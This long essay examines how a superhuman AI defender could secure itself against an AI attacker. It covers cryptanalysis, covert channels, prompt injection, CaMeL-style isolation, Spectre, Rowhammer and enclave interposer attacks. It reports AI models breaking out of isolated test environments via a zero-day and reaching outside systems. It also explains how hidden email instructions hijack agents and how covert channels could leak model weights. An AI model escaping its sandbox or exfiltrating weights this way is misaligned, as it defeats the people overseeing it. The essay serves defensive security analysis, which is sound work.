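Everyday digital security assumes that secure public-key cryptography is possible, a scenario Russell Impagliazzo called Cryptomania. A superintelligence can't change whether that assumption is true, but it might find out before anyone else.

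OpenAI has refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The hypothesis was that solving the hardest logical formulas with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. P can still differ from NP without it. The result also doesn't automatically threaten AES, because rewriting a key search as a formula adds thousands of variables. With 10,000 variables, solving the formula in 2ᶜⁿ steps would be easier than guessing a 128-bit key only if c were below about 0.013.

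### How SIKE collapsed

In July 2022 the US standards agency NIST was still considering SIKE, a key-agreement method designed to resist quantum computers. Within about a month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that needed only an ordinary computer. It broke the smallest version, which was supposed to be about as strong as a 128-bit key, in about an hour on a single processor core. Breaking the largest version took about 21 hours, so the extra bits added less than a day to the attack.

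The attack on SIKE used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, years before the scheme existed. An AI that knows the whole mathematical literature should be especially good at finding such connections between older theorems and newer cryptographic schemes.

### What AI has attacked so far

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found, including one on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST is considering as a standard. The model exploited a previously unknown symmetry in HAWK's mathematics to recover a key from a small test version in under four hours on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026).

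The cryptographer Aumasson (2026) estimates in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the security of the full-sized HAWK-512 falls from 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to 81. A 20-bit loss means an attack needs about a million times less computation, though it is still impractical. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* that the HAWK result took 60 hours and that each discovery cost about $100,000.

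The other attack was on a version of AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the attack it builds on, a gain of less than ten bits, but still needs an impractical amount of data. Aumasson suggests that the model's failure to find anything stronger against AES, which has already survived decades of human attempts, may be the more significant result.

AI has had more success against less established designs. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents propose and test attacks before a human reviewed them. This work showed that eight published constructions did not do what their designers had claimed. In one, two different readable messages had the same digest, the short summary that a signature scheme signs, so a signature on one message would also be valid for the other. In every case the construction was faulty, but the hard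 problem underlying it stayed hard.

In November, Anthropic published an attack on lattice problems, which involve regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST's main standards for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with extra structure that makes them efficient. Anthropic's AI found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. If n is the size of each structured part and the number of parts is fixed, its running time grows roughly as

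n^(c × log n)

for some constant c. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent, measured in bits, by only about 27 percent. Against an attack that takes exponential time, the exponent would double.

This is a serious theoretical result with no practical use yet. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, far more than older attacks need. The standards also gain strength by adding parts rather than by increasing n, which stays at 256. Ryan (2026) also concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm doesn't break lattice cryptography. The panel expects improvements, but nobody knows whether they will make the attack practical. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers,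 and none at all on mainstream systems with unstructured lattices.

### A weakness in deployed cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithm or describe any immediate threat to the public, and they said NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected.

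The reported weakness appears to be in elliptic-curve cryptography, which most secure websites use. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites New York Times sources who say the problem is in a "weaker version" of it and could be exploited without a quantum computer. Google has not said that P-256, a common elliptic curve, is broken, but on March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites, if their keys use it (Google, *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026).

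Others suspect a wider problem. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, was briefed on the findings and tells people to assume that the findings concern anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But the US National Security Agency suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), which would be odd advice if RSA had been broken. Nobody has publicly shown that a deployed standard has been broken, but at least one has probably lost some of its safety margin, and very few people know how much.

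A weakness in a cryptographic scheme is like a zero-day in every system that uses it, and replacing the scheme takes much longer than installing a patch. Hurst (2026) reports in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an authority with a P-256 key. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography by years, but still expect it to last into the first half of 2027. A superhuman defender that controlled all its own software could presumably switch much faster.

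Responding quickly can't protect messages that B has already sent. If A recorded B transferring its weights last year, A can decrypt the recording whenever it learns how. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Signatures are easier to protect, because a forgery works only while somebody still accepts the old scheme.

B can also try to break its own schemes before relying on them. The two companies make this argument for testing their models, and AES earned its reputation the same way. The review group asks AI companies to publish which systems resisted their models and how much effort they put into breaking them, so that defenders can judge how thoroughly each system has been tested.

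### Spreading the bet

Longer keys and larger versions of a scheme protect B against gradual improvements in attacks. If B wants 128 bits of security and starts with 256, it can lose far more than the 20 to 47 bits that HAWK-512 may have lost and still meet its target. Size gives little protection once someone finds a fast general method, as happened with SIKE.

B can prepare for that by combining schemes, so that A has to break all of them. Google recommends that websites use both ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve method called X25519 to agree on keys, which adds about two kilobytes per connection. About 70 percent of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually paired with an older method (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). As with layers of defense, the protection is weaker if one advance defeats both schemes. A large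 quantum computer would break X25519, and a much-improved version of Anthropic's quantum algorithm could break ML-KEM on the same machine. The review group therefore wants NIST to standardize more schemes based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

Signatures have a more conservative fallback that needs only a good hash function, which turns any data into a short digest and is hard to reverse. In the simplest version, B generates two random secrets for each of the 256 bits in a digest and publishes the hashes of all 512. To sign a message, B hashes it and reveals one secret from each pair, depending on whether the corresponding bit of the digest is 0 or 1. Anyone can hash the revealed secrets and compare them with the published list, but A can't produce the secrets B didn't reveal.

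Such a key can safely sign only one message, and the signature is 8 kilobytes. NIST's reusable version has signatures of about 8 to 50 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a typical elliptic-curve signature. Signatures this large would burden a busy website, but their size hardly matters when B signs its own software updates.

### Security without a hard problem

Information-theoretic security holds against unlimited computing power, because the attacker never receives enough information to find the secret. The standard example is the one-time pad. B combines a message m with a random key k of the same length, using the bit-by-bit operation from the KRACK attack:

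c = m ⊕ k

A intercepts c. For every possible message of the same length as c, exactly one key would have produced c, and all keys were equally likely. So however intelligent A is, it learns only the message's length.

But B needs as much fresh key as it has data to send, and must never reuse any of it. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no perfectly secret method can use less key. If a courier takes a 20-terabyte drive of random bits from one of B's data centers to another, B can send one megabyte per second between them for about seven and a half months before the key runs out.

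A one-time pad doesn't stop A from altering messages, since flipping a bit of c flips the same bit of m. Detecting changes takes far less key than secrecy does. B can divide a message into L blocks, m₁ to m_L, treat each as a number, and attach the tag

s + m₁r + m₂r² + … + m_L rᴸ (mod p)

Here p is a prime slightly above 2¹²⁸, and r and s are secret random numbers, with a new s for each message. If A changes any blocks, its chance of supplying the right tag is at most L / p. For a terabyte in 16-byte blocks, that limit is about 2 in 10²⁸, and B needs only about 32 bytes of key.

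Secret sharing protects stored data in a similar way. Suppose B wants to split a secret number among five sites so that any two can recover it. B draws a random straight line whose height at zero is the secret, and gives each site a different point on the line. Any two sites can work out the line from their points, but one site can't because its point fits every possible secret equally well. B does the arithmetic modulo a prime to make this exact. One terabyte of weights takes up five terabytes when stored this way, and A has to break into two sites to steal them. B can lose three sites without losing the data. B can keep backups this way, but has to reassemble the weights to run them.

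### If public-key cryptography failed

In Minicrypt, losing public-key encryption would barely affect B's two data centers. Once someone had carried a 32-byte key from one to the other, B could encrypt practically unlimited amounts of data between them with a cipher like AES. B could still sign its software with hash-based signatures. Strangers who had never exchanged a key would lose much more, including most of the secure web.

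Even strangers could keep secrets briefly, using a method Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s. One side sends n puzzles, each of which takes about n steps to solve and contains a different key. The other side solves one at random and announces the label inside it, which tells the sender which key to use. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle has that label and has to solve half of them on average, which takes about n² / 2 steps. With a trillion puzzles, A would need about six days on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. The sender would have to transmit tens of terabytes of puzzles to get those six days of secrecy.

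In Algorithmica, public-key signatures would be insecure too, because A could work out the private key from the public one. B could still use one-time pads, authentication tags and secret sharing, as long as it had delivered the keys in advance. It could authorize software updates with secret keys stored in its machines, instead of signatures that anyone can check.

A practical method of solving NP problems would also help B, since finding a reasonably short proof is one of them. B could quickly find a proof of its software's security whenever a reasonably short one existed, though A would find flaws faster in anything B had left unproved. The seL4 kernel's separation of programs and the limit on how fast data can leave the building don't depend on cryptography. B's worst loss would be that A could read anything B had ever sent under ordinary encryption, if A had kept a copy.

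## What exposure remains in a system that must deal with the outside world?

Suppose B's code is perfect, every proof about it is sound, and nobody can break its encryption. A's remaining options depend on what B does for other people. If B's machine reads no outside data and sends nothing out, A can attack only the hardware and its power supply, but the machine is useless. Each function B adds makes the machine more useful and gives A something else to attack.

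### Keeping a machine sealed

An air gap is the absence of any connection between a computer and outside networks. A defender can mistakenly believe a system has one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which its models gained access to real organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's first search for such cases missed a set of test runs that also had internet access.

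OpenAI had a different failure in July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, several OpenAI models used a zero-day to break out of an isolated test environment, then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In both cases the AI got out, but an attacker could use the same kinds of opening to get in. A superhuman defender could constantly check its own connections and leave out a network cable instead of relying on software to block the connection.

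A one-way link is less drastic. It can be an optical fiber with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so that no software can send data backward. If the link points inward, A can send B harmful data but can't get B's secrets back through it. If it points outward, A can read whatever B sends but can't use the link to change anything inside. A power station could publish its readings this way without accepting commands from anyone. But a one-way link can't carry both a question and its answer. The sender also can't learn over the link whether its data arrived, so it has to send extra copies.

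### Too many requests

Once B accepts requests from the public, A can overload it by sending too many. Suppose B can handle 10,000 requests a second and its customers send 5,000. If A adds a million a second that look like theirs, B can handle only about 1 percent of the total, and about 99 percent of the customers' requests go unanswered. B has no bug to fix, because its programs are already handling requests as fast as the hardware allows.

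B could make each sender solve a small puzzle that takes a tenth of a second of computing. Customers would hardly notice, but A would need 100,000 processors to keep up its million requests a second. That would stop a small criminal group, but A has its own data center. B could also accept requests only from known customers, who attach a tag made with a secret key, and discard the rest with little computing. New customers would then need another way to sign up, and A could still fill the cable with traffic before B checks any tags.

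Flooding is therefore mostly a contest of resources, and greater intelligence helps B less here than in finding bugs. B's best protection is to depend less on the public service. If its own data centers communicate over separate lines, B can keep running and repairing itself even while a flood stops it from serving customers.

### What an answer gives away

Sending answers puts B's secrets at risk. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can see if the program gives wrong results, but there is usually no sign if it secretly passes the data to its owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. B faces it with any component that A might control or deceive, including B's own model.

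Some leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner can read. A program could also encode a few bits in something meant for another purpose, such as the amount of its bill. Or it could alternate between heavy and light use of the machine while another program measures the resulting slowdown. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for routes like this last one, which were not intended to carry information at all.

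Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson considered this impractical. He proposed letting the customer decide in advance everything the program puts into any channel that could leak information. For example, a service that answers questions could send every answer exactly one minute after the question, so that the delay reveals nothing. But if most answers take a second to produce, customers would usually wait an extra 59 seconds. The service could instead send each answer after 1, 10 or 60 seconds, using the shortest delay it can meet. The choice among three delays reveals at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per answer.

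B can block only the channels it knows about. Lampson wrote that in even moderately complex systems "there is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel". This counts against Davidad's hope that a designer can list them all, though less so for a very small component, such as the gate described earlier between B's weights and the network.

The strictest standard is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. It requires that nothing outsiders can observe depends on the secrets, as in the seL4 confidentiality theorem. B can apply this standard between components that don't need to communicate, but not between its weights and its customers, because B's answers depend on its weights and so must reveal something about them.

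B can still limit how much its responses reveal. If a customer can distinguish M possible responses, counting differences in timing, each response reveals at most log₂ M bits. A yes-or-no answer with constant timing therefore reveals at most one bit. If A could ask about any single bit of a 256-bit key, it would need 256 questions to learn the whole key. If it could only ask whether a particular guess was right, it would need about 2²⁵⁵ guesses on average. B can therefore protect the key much more by restricting which questions it answers than by shortening its answers.

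### How long a leak takes

Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels where blocking them would be too burdensome. The time needed to leak a secret is its size divided by the leak rate.

| Leak rate | 256-bit key | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per hour | 11 days | 900 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 1,000 bits per second | a quarter of a second | 250 years |
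| 80,000 bits per second | 3 milliseconds | 3 years |

The last row is the gate's limit of 10 kilobytes a second. Such limits protect large models well but protect keys badly, because keys are so small. B should therefore replace its keys often and keep them in a separate component that can sign or decrypt data but has no function for revealing a key. If a key leaks at one bit per hour and B replaces it daily, A learns at most 24 of its 256 bits, which leaves far too many possibilities to try.

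Adding noise to a channel slows a leak but usually doesn't stop it, because the sender can repeat and encode the message. If noise flips 45 percent of the signals, each signal still carries about 0.007 bits. Sending a 256-bit key then takes about 35,000 signals. At one signal per second, A gets the key in about ten hours, compared with about four minutes without noise.

Limits on output also limit B's business. If an answer takes two kilobytes, roughly a page of text, the gate lets through five answers a second, or 432,000 a day. A service that gives 100 million such answers a day sends out a terabyte every five days. If A could hide stolen data in 1 percent of that output, it would have the weights in about 500 days. A might not need the weights, since it could train its own model to imitate B's answers. No confinement rule prevents this, because B intends to send those answers.

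### Updates, sensors and strangers

B could refuse all updates, but it could not then fix any mistakes in its specifications. If it accepts them, A can try to control what they contain. B's rule of installing only programs that come with a valid proof limits the damage from ordinary software updates. It helps much less when the update is a new version of B's model, which has no full specification.

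An attacker can also exploit a system by manipulating what its sensors measure. Suppose B must shut down its processors if the room gets hotter than 40 degrees. If A blows hot air at the thermometer, B will follow its specification and shut down a data center that isn't overheating. Digital signatures don't prevent this, because they show which sensor sent a reading, not whether the reading matches the room's temperature.

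Several sensors are better than one. If B has five thermometers and uses the middle reading, A can falsify any two of them and the result will still lie between the lowest and highest of the other three readings. But A may be able to falsify all five in the same way, especially if they are the same model. The more drastic B's automatic response to danger is, the more A gains by faking it. For example, if B uses the self-disabling chips that Davidad describes, A can destroy them by imitating the signs of tampering.

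Trade leaves B exposed because, to buy replacement parts, it has to reveal something about what it needs and rely on evidence about what the seller delivers. Verified software can ensure that B pays only once and only the agreed price, but it can't establish that a sealed crate contains what the invoice lists. B can test samples, spread its orders among several suppliers and withhold part of the payment, but A could control more than one of those suppliers.

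### Text that works as an order

A specification for the 64-byte buffer could state the right result for every possible message. Nobody can write such a specification for a task like "read this email and do what its recipient would want", because the right result depends on what the words mean and what people want. Language models can do such tasks, but without a complete specification there is no proof that they always do them correctly.

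AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while doing a task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) gives the example of an email with hidden text telling an assistant to forward a month of internal messages. If the attack works, the assistant treats the text as an order from its user. The simple input formats discussed earlier can't prevent this, because the email is correctly formatted.

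The best models now resist nearly all fixed attacks. On a benchmark built from attacks submitted to public competitions, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0 percent of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 24 to 53 percent against most models from other companies.

Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker can adapt them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded on between 0.5 and 4 percent of the tasks. When an attacker had up to 64 tries to revise each attack, the success rate rose to between 31 and 95 percent. Adaptive attacks can also defeat defenses added to a model. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), they compromised defended agents about 92 percent of the time on average. On one type of agent, one defense held the original attacks to a 16 percent success rate,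 but the adapted attacks succeeded 81 percent of the time.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the closest thing to a contest between A and B. In it, 16 cooperating AI agents tried to make a model take an action unrelated to its task. In some tests, the attacking agents ran on the same model as the defender. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which the defender resisted 150 tries.

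| Defender | Attacker using the same model | Attacker using Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 87% |

The three newer models did much better than the oldest against an equal attacker. This is mildly encouraging for B, though four models from one company are too few to establish a trend. The weaker Gemini models never beat Argon within 150 tries. But when Argon attacked itself with the full 320 tries, its resistance fell from 87 to 66 percent.

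Attackers were especially effective when they shared what they learned. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon in 35 percent of scenarios when Argon had no record of earlier successes, but in only 5 percent when the attackers could save each success and reuse it in later scenarios. As with layers of defense, B can't treat successive attacks as independent.

The test left out two protections that B would have. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defenses outside the Gemini models and chose mostly harmless actions as the attacker's goals, so a model's ability to recognize dangerous actions was little help.

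In Anthropic's tests, a strong adaptive attacker with 200 tries per scenario succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 coding scenarios, even with filters inspecting what Fable 5.1 read. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically generous to the attacker, which had trained on the same scenarios. In the version without the filters, every successful attack occurred when Claude Opus 4.8 was answering, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Opus 4.8 is an older model that takes over when a separate safeguard against misuse flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk, so that safeguard gave attackers a weaker model to target.

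In a separate test of web browsing, no attack succeeded in any of 110 scenarios with all safeguards on. But the testers had developed those attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the new one, so the result is weak evidence of how an attacker like A would fare.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that it isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on." A superhuman B should be much harder to fool than today's models. With current methods, though, its resistance could be tested but not proven, and B would have to keep up with A.

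### Keeping outside text away from decisions

B can get a stronger guarantee by limiting what a deceived model can do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, a 2025 design that divides the work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A reading model extracts facts from outside text, such as a date or an address, but can't take actions. An ordinary program then carries out the plan and labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Instructions hidden in an email can make the reading model extract the wrong address, but they never reach the planning model.

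*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies noninterference to such designs, this time to protect integrity. If the labels are right, changing the untrusted text can't change any data labeled as trusted. In one example, an agent sends a message whose subject and body are trusted, but it takes the recipient's address from an outside email. An attacker who wrote that email can't change the subject or body but can choose who receives the message. To keep a confidential message from the attacker, the agent needs a separate rule about who may read it.

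*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that attackers can also influence which part of a plan the agent carries out. Suppose the plan is to pay an invoice if it is due and file it otherwise. A forged due date can trigger the payment, although it can't add a step that the plan doesn't contain. If a plan has eight possible branches, outside text has at most three bits of control over which one the agent takes. This limit makes the danger easier to examine, but a single harmful branch may be enough for an attacker to succeed.

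A simpler approach is to let one model do everything and have a separate program block actions that break fixed rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a defense of this kind, Progent, reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An adaptive attack did no better, but the researchers wrote it by hand and tried only one type, so this was a much weaker test than Google DeepMind's, which used 16 cooperating agents.

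These designs work best when the user can say in advance what the agent should do. CaMeL can summarize an email or copy a date into a calendar, but it can't safely carry out "do whatever this client's email asks", because the next step depends on the untrusted text. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that attacks on an undefended model doing banking tasks succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when the user had specified the task fully, and 66.7 percent when the user had left the most to the agent.

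Filtering out suspicious text can also make an agent less useful. In another AutoDojo test, a filter stopped every fixed attack, but the agent completed 54.4 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 89.5 percent. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time.

B could use a CaMeL-like design for its most important decisions, such as moving its weights or changing its software, and give its other agents more freedom. The planner for those decisions would receive only requests from B's owner and facts that B had checked some other way, with no outside text. This would make B slower to respond to new events. If a stranger sent a truthful warning about a flaw in B's hardware, for example, the planner couldn't act on it until B had confirmed the flaw for itself.

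## Can the hardware beneath the software be trusted?

The kernel, the gate and the proof checker that protect B run on chips, and the proofs about them assume those chips behave as their manuals describe. Real chips also take different amounts of time to process different data, and their memory sometimes changes when no program has written to it. A has more ways to attack if someone working for it has physical access to B's machines, or had access before B bought them.

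### Leaks from a processor that guesses

Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers published in January 2018, lets an attacker learn secrets from a program with no bug in it. It exploits the guesses processors make to save time. When a program reaches a check such as "is n less than 64?", n may not have arrived from memory yet, so the processor guesses the answer and carries on. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but whatever it loaded into the cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data) stays there.

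Suppose one of B's programs contains these lines:

```
if n < 64:
    look up table[buffer[n]]
```

If A also has a program running on the same processor, the attack works as follows:

1. A sends many valid values of n, so the processor comes to expect the check to pass.
2. A sends n = 5,000, which points to a secret byte elsewhere in memory. The processor guesses that the check will pass, reads the secret, say 83, and loads entry 83 of the table into the cache.
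3. The processor finds that the check failed and discards its results, but entry 83 stays in the cache.
4. A's program times how long each of the 256 entries takes to load. Entry 83 is the fastest, so the secret byte is 83.

A proof that this program never reads outside the buffer would still be correct, because the manual doesn't cover discarded guesses. Programmers can tell the processor not to guess at dangerous points, but this slows programs down, and researchers keep finding new variants of the attack. *SKYFALL* describes one in AMD processors, which use a short code computed from each address to guess where in the cache the data is. Two addresses can have the same code, and the attack uses such collisions to read data belonging to protected virtual machines. It gets around some of AMD's fixes for an earlier attack of the same kind.

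### Bits that flip

Rowhammer changes data instead of leaking it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program reads the same rows often enough before the chip refreshes its charges, cells in neighboring rows can lose their charge, turning a 1 into a 0. The program doesn't need permission to access those neighboring rows. Dullien's password server example let an attacker flip one bit of memory, and Rowhammer is a way to do that on a real machine.

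The problem has grown as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. Yoongu Kim and colleagues, who described the effect in 2014, needed at least 139,000 accesses to flip a bit. By 2020 about 4,800 were enough on some newer chips. Juffinger (2025) says in *Side-Channel Security* that the problem gets worse with every new generation of memory. In 2025 an attack called Phoenix took full control of computers with DDR5, the current generation, in under two minutes, according to SecurityWeek. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits so that it can repair a flipped one, but The Hacker News reports that an attack called GPUThor defeated it on an Nvidia graphics card in August 2026 and took over the host computer.

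Cojocar and Leong of Intel write in *Rowhammer* that attackers have bypassed several defenses that once seemed to work. A defense can also create a new leak. Some memory pauses to protect nearby rows when a program reads one row too often, and other programs can measure the pause. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports using these pauses to send messages between programs at up to 48.7 kilobits per second. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take about 5 milliseconds, and sending a terabyte of model weights would take about five years.

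### What the attacker needs

Skeptics think the danger of these attacks is greatly exaggerated. They argue that an attacker has to know exactly how the target's memory is laid out and usually has to run code on the target, so a defender who refuses to run strangers' code has little to fear. The record so far supports them. Antipov (2026) reports in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* that AMD slowed DDR5 memory to guard against Rowhammer although nobody had seen a real incident.

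That record is weaker evidence about A than about today's criminals, who can usually get in through an ordinary software flaw or with a stolen password. If B has closed those routes, A has much more reason to attack the hardware.

A could get some of the knowledge it needs by buying the same model of server and experimenting on it, as human researchers already do. But the cells that flip easily differ from one memory module to the next, even among modules of the same model. However intelligent A is, it would have to test B's own modules to find their weak cells.

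B can keep A from running code on its hardware much more easily than it can hide which hardware it chose. Some attacks work without running code on the target, though. In *NetSpectre* (2018), Michael Schwarz and colleagues leaked data from a machine by sending it network requests and timing the answers, but they got only about 15 bits an hour on a local network. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 17 hours, and leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 60 million years.

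The skeptics' answer works less well for a defender with a small verified core, because A may take over a buggy program outside the core and use it to run code on B's hardware. seL4's integrity theorem doesn't protect against a program that can flip bits in the core's memory. B should therefore run the core on separate processors and memory. The extra hardware seems cheap, since the core is small.

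### Enclaves and a $159 circuit board

Cloud companies sell trusted execution environments, or enclaves, which are meant to protect a program even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops other software from reading it. It also signs a report, called an attestation, that lets a remote customer check what software the enclave started with. B might use enclaves to run copies of itself on rented machines, or to protect its weights from its own technicians.

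In 2025 researchers broke the leading enclaves with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. A stronger attack followed in 2026.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Read encrypted data and recovered secrets, including Intel attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and changed protected memory |
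| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Stole Intel attestation keys and took signing keys from an AMD enclave |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Read and changed protected memory and forged Intel attestations |

The costs for Battering RAM and WireTap come from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped build Battering RAM, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Experts had thought such equipment was far more expensive. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of $170,000 and say hobbyists could build their version with tweezers and a soldering iron. Installing it takes about three minutes, though the attacker also has to control the machine's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

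TEE.fail works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. When the enclave signs something, it repeatedly looks up entries in a table, and a few bits of a secret number determine each lookup. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry and then watches which entries the enclave fetches. If each lookup depends on four bits, 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number, from which the attacker can calculate the signing key. Chuang and colleagues had to watch only one signature. With the stolen key they could sign false attestations, and they also passed Nvidia's check for protected AI chips while running programs with no protection.

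DDRop exploits a different gap, which is that the processor can check that data in memory is encrypted but not that it is the latest version. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built an interposer that makes the memory module ignore a write and hides the error signal, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. On Intel machines, trusted firmware blanks each new page of the table that records which memory a virtual machine may use. The attack drops that write, so the page keeps entries the attacker left there. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any memory address, including where the record of what software it started with is stored. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first active attack of this kind on DDR5.

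The manufacturers responded to the 2025 attacks by saying they had never promised protection against someone with physical access. Intel (2025) did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. It suggested an optional integrity mode that helps against Battering RAM, though DDRop can forge attestations even in that mode. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change the company's position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix. These responses are consistent with the companies' documents but not with how some customers use the product. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain services that accept any machine with a valid attestation, regardless of its location or owner.

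Attackers don't always need physical access. *Mior* (2026) broke AMD's enclaves with software alone, by redirecting the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controlled. The startup checks passed even though the protections were never in place. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the seed of a root key from an AMD server chip, also using only software.

Better memory encryption is possible. An older Intel enclave for personal computers changed the encryption at every write and resisted these attacks, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. A standard way to detect old data is a tree of counters in which each entry verifies the eight below it. To cover memory in 64-byte pieces, the tree needs 8 levels for 512 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte, and each level can add work when the processor writes to memory. B might accept the slowdown, but cloud companies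 chose speed, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

Sakurai proposes instead that the organization holding a machine sign its processor's unique number, so that a customer could check that the machine sits in a guarded building. This works for B's own data centers and reduces the problem to guarding them, but Sakurai leaves out attackers who tampered with the machine before it arrived.

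### A sealed box

Davidad wants hardware that stays secure even when an adversary has physical possession of it. His design surrounds the processor with sensors for heat, movement, impact and electrical interference, and with sources of electromagnetic and ultrasonic noise. Each chip creates its decryption key from tiny manufacturing irregularities, and fuses are buried among the layers that produce the key. Cutting into the chip would disturb those layers or set off the fuses, making the data unreadable. Encrypted links would connect many such processors into a cluster.

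He thinks this is feasible because every leak has to cross a bounded surface and weakens with distance. If a signal's power falls with the square of distance, a receiver 10 meters away gets a millionth of the power it would get at one centimeter. A can make up for this by averaging a million repetitions, which takes about 17 minutes at 1,000 repetitions a second. But metal shielding helps B more than repetition helps A, because doubling the shield's thickness roughly squares the fraction of the signal that gets through. If one sheet lets through a millionth, two let through about a millionth of a millionth.

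A larger enclosure is also easier to guard per computer. A cube that holds a thousand computers has only a hundred times the surface of a cube that holds one, so B has a tenth as much wall to guard for each computer. The wall is hardest to guard where power cables and cooling pipes pass through it. The current a processor draws varies with the data it handles, so the power cable could leak information about that data. B could smooth the current with batteries and filters inside the box.

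Davidad divides the design into six smaller problems and says they are "still not all completely solved". His geometric argument seems sound, and the design gives B a much better chance against physical attack than today's enclaves do. But the argument covers only what crosses the wall after the box is sealed. If A altered a chip beforehand, that chip is already inside and can send secrets out through the connection B built for its customers.

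### Tampering before delivery

De Meulemeester and colleagues list planted interposers and swapped memory modules among the ways to carry out their attack. B could find an interposer by looking for an extra circuit board, but changes inside a chip are much harder to see.

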